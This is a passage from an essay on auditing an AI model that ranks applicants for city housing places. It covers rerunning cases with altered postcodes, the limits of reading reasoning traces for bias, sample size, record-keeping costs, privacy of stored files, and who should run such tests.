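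An auditor who searched the traces for prejudiced language instead of doing the reruns would be relying on a weak link between biased reasoning and biased answers. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning steps and answers of five models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6, which means that bias in the reasoning accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the answers' bias.

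### What remains unknown

The audit doesn't show which of the 60 changes the postcode caused, so it doesn't settle A's complaint. To settle it, the auditor has to repeat A's comparison many times. Suppose B comes first in 19 of 20 runs of the original file, in 9 of 20 after the auditor changes A's postcode, and in 4 of 20 if the auditor instead removes B's children from the form. Then both factors affected the ranking. The trace was right about the children, but A would have had a roughly even chance of ranking first with a different old address.

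The model might react to any edit. To check this, the auditor should run the 400 files a third time with a meaningless change, such as a new reference number. If that changed 55 recommendations, the postcode would no longer appear to have a special effect, but the city would have a model that responds to meaningless edits, which is a different and possibly worse problem.

The numbers also don't show why the postcode matters. The model may treat a district as a sign of poverty, crime or ethnicity, or treat living nearby as a sign that someone has relatives to stay with. Only some of these would be unlawful. To find out whether any group loses out, the auditor needs results broken down by group and district, and 60 changes spread over a dozen districts are too few for that.

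Even if the altered files had changed only 20 recommendations instead of 60, and the gap had been 1 point, a sample of this size couldn't have ruled out a real effect of about 4 points. The form may also reveal the district in other ways, such as through a child's school. *Biases in the Blind Spot* cites Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that models in hiring tests inferred sensitive characteristics from subtle cues. If the school on A's form still points to the old district, changing the postcode alone will understate the effect and may produce a file that makes no sense.

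Finally, the auditor tested the model's recommendations, not the officers' decisions. If officers had reversed most of the affected rankings, fewer households would have suffered. The auditor can check whether they did by using the row on the human decision to compare the officer's choice with the model's in each of the 60 cases.

### What it costs to keep and test such records

At three cents a run, computing for 800 runs costs 24 dollars. Most of the expense is staff time spent agreeing on the test, preparing realistic changes and reading 60 traces.

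Writing the records takes more time than testing them. If officers spend five minutes on each record and the city fills 2,000 places a year, they will spend about 167 hours a year writing them. The city shouldn't ask for a record of every comparison the model makes. Brandes would reserve such records for disputed matters that other people will rely on, and an ordinary event log is enough for the rest. One record per place allocated, with automatic logs of the comparisons behind it, seems about right.

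Officers may also start copying their answers. All five sample records that came with Brandes's format passed the four checks, even though they gave the same route of challenge, word for word, for unrelated subjects. Software can detect such repetition by comparing records.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the files needed for the test contain a lot of information about vulnerable people. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries where possible, and keeping the full text under tighter control. That is good practice, but nobody can rerun a model on a hash. Hashing also doesn't hide something as short as a postcode, since anyone can hash every postcode in the country and look for a match.

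The city could put the full forms and traces in a restricted store and only their hashes in the chained log. Deleting A's form later would then leave the chain intact. Cobbe and colleagues would also have the city log who looks at the stored files. If the city ran the audit every quarter, while the forms still exist, it could keep the results for years without keeping people's details. It needs to keep the files for an individual case at least until the deadline for challenging it, which may fall after the six months for which EU law requires logs to be kept.

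The model must also remain available for testing. A city that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy indefinitely, but a customer of a closed model depends on the provider to keep offering the same version. Once the provider withdraws that version, an auditor can test only its successor, so the customer should run its tests while the version is still in service.

### Who should run the test?

The supplier should run the test first, because only the supplier can fix the model before anyone gets hurt. But the supplier doesn't have the city's files, and postcodes may have no effect on a tool's output in one city and a strong effect in another. So the city must repeat the test on its own cases before it relies on the tool, and again after every change of model or prompt.

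An outside auditor should draw the sample of files, choose the changes and run the model on a machine that the city doesn't control. Otherwise the city could choose easy files, try several sets of postcodes and report the mildest result. Fixing the decision rule before the test protects the city too, because an auditor who tries 40 different changes will probably find one that seems to matter by chance.

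The auditor needs a right to do all this, and the city should secure it when buying the tool. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the software belonged to another company that claimed it as intellectual property. A contract that guarantees access to the model, prompt and settings would prevent this problem.

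A can't run the test alone because it also requires B's form. An independent expert could run it for both, under a duty of confidentiality, and report only how often the ranking changed. With an open-weight model and a complete record, this would probably take an afternoon.
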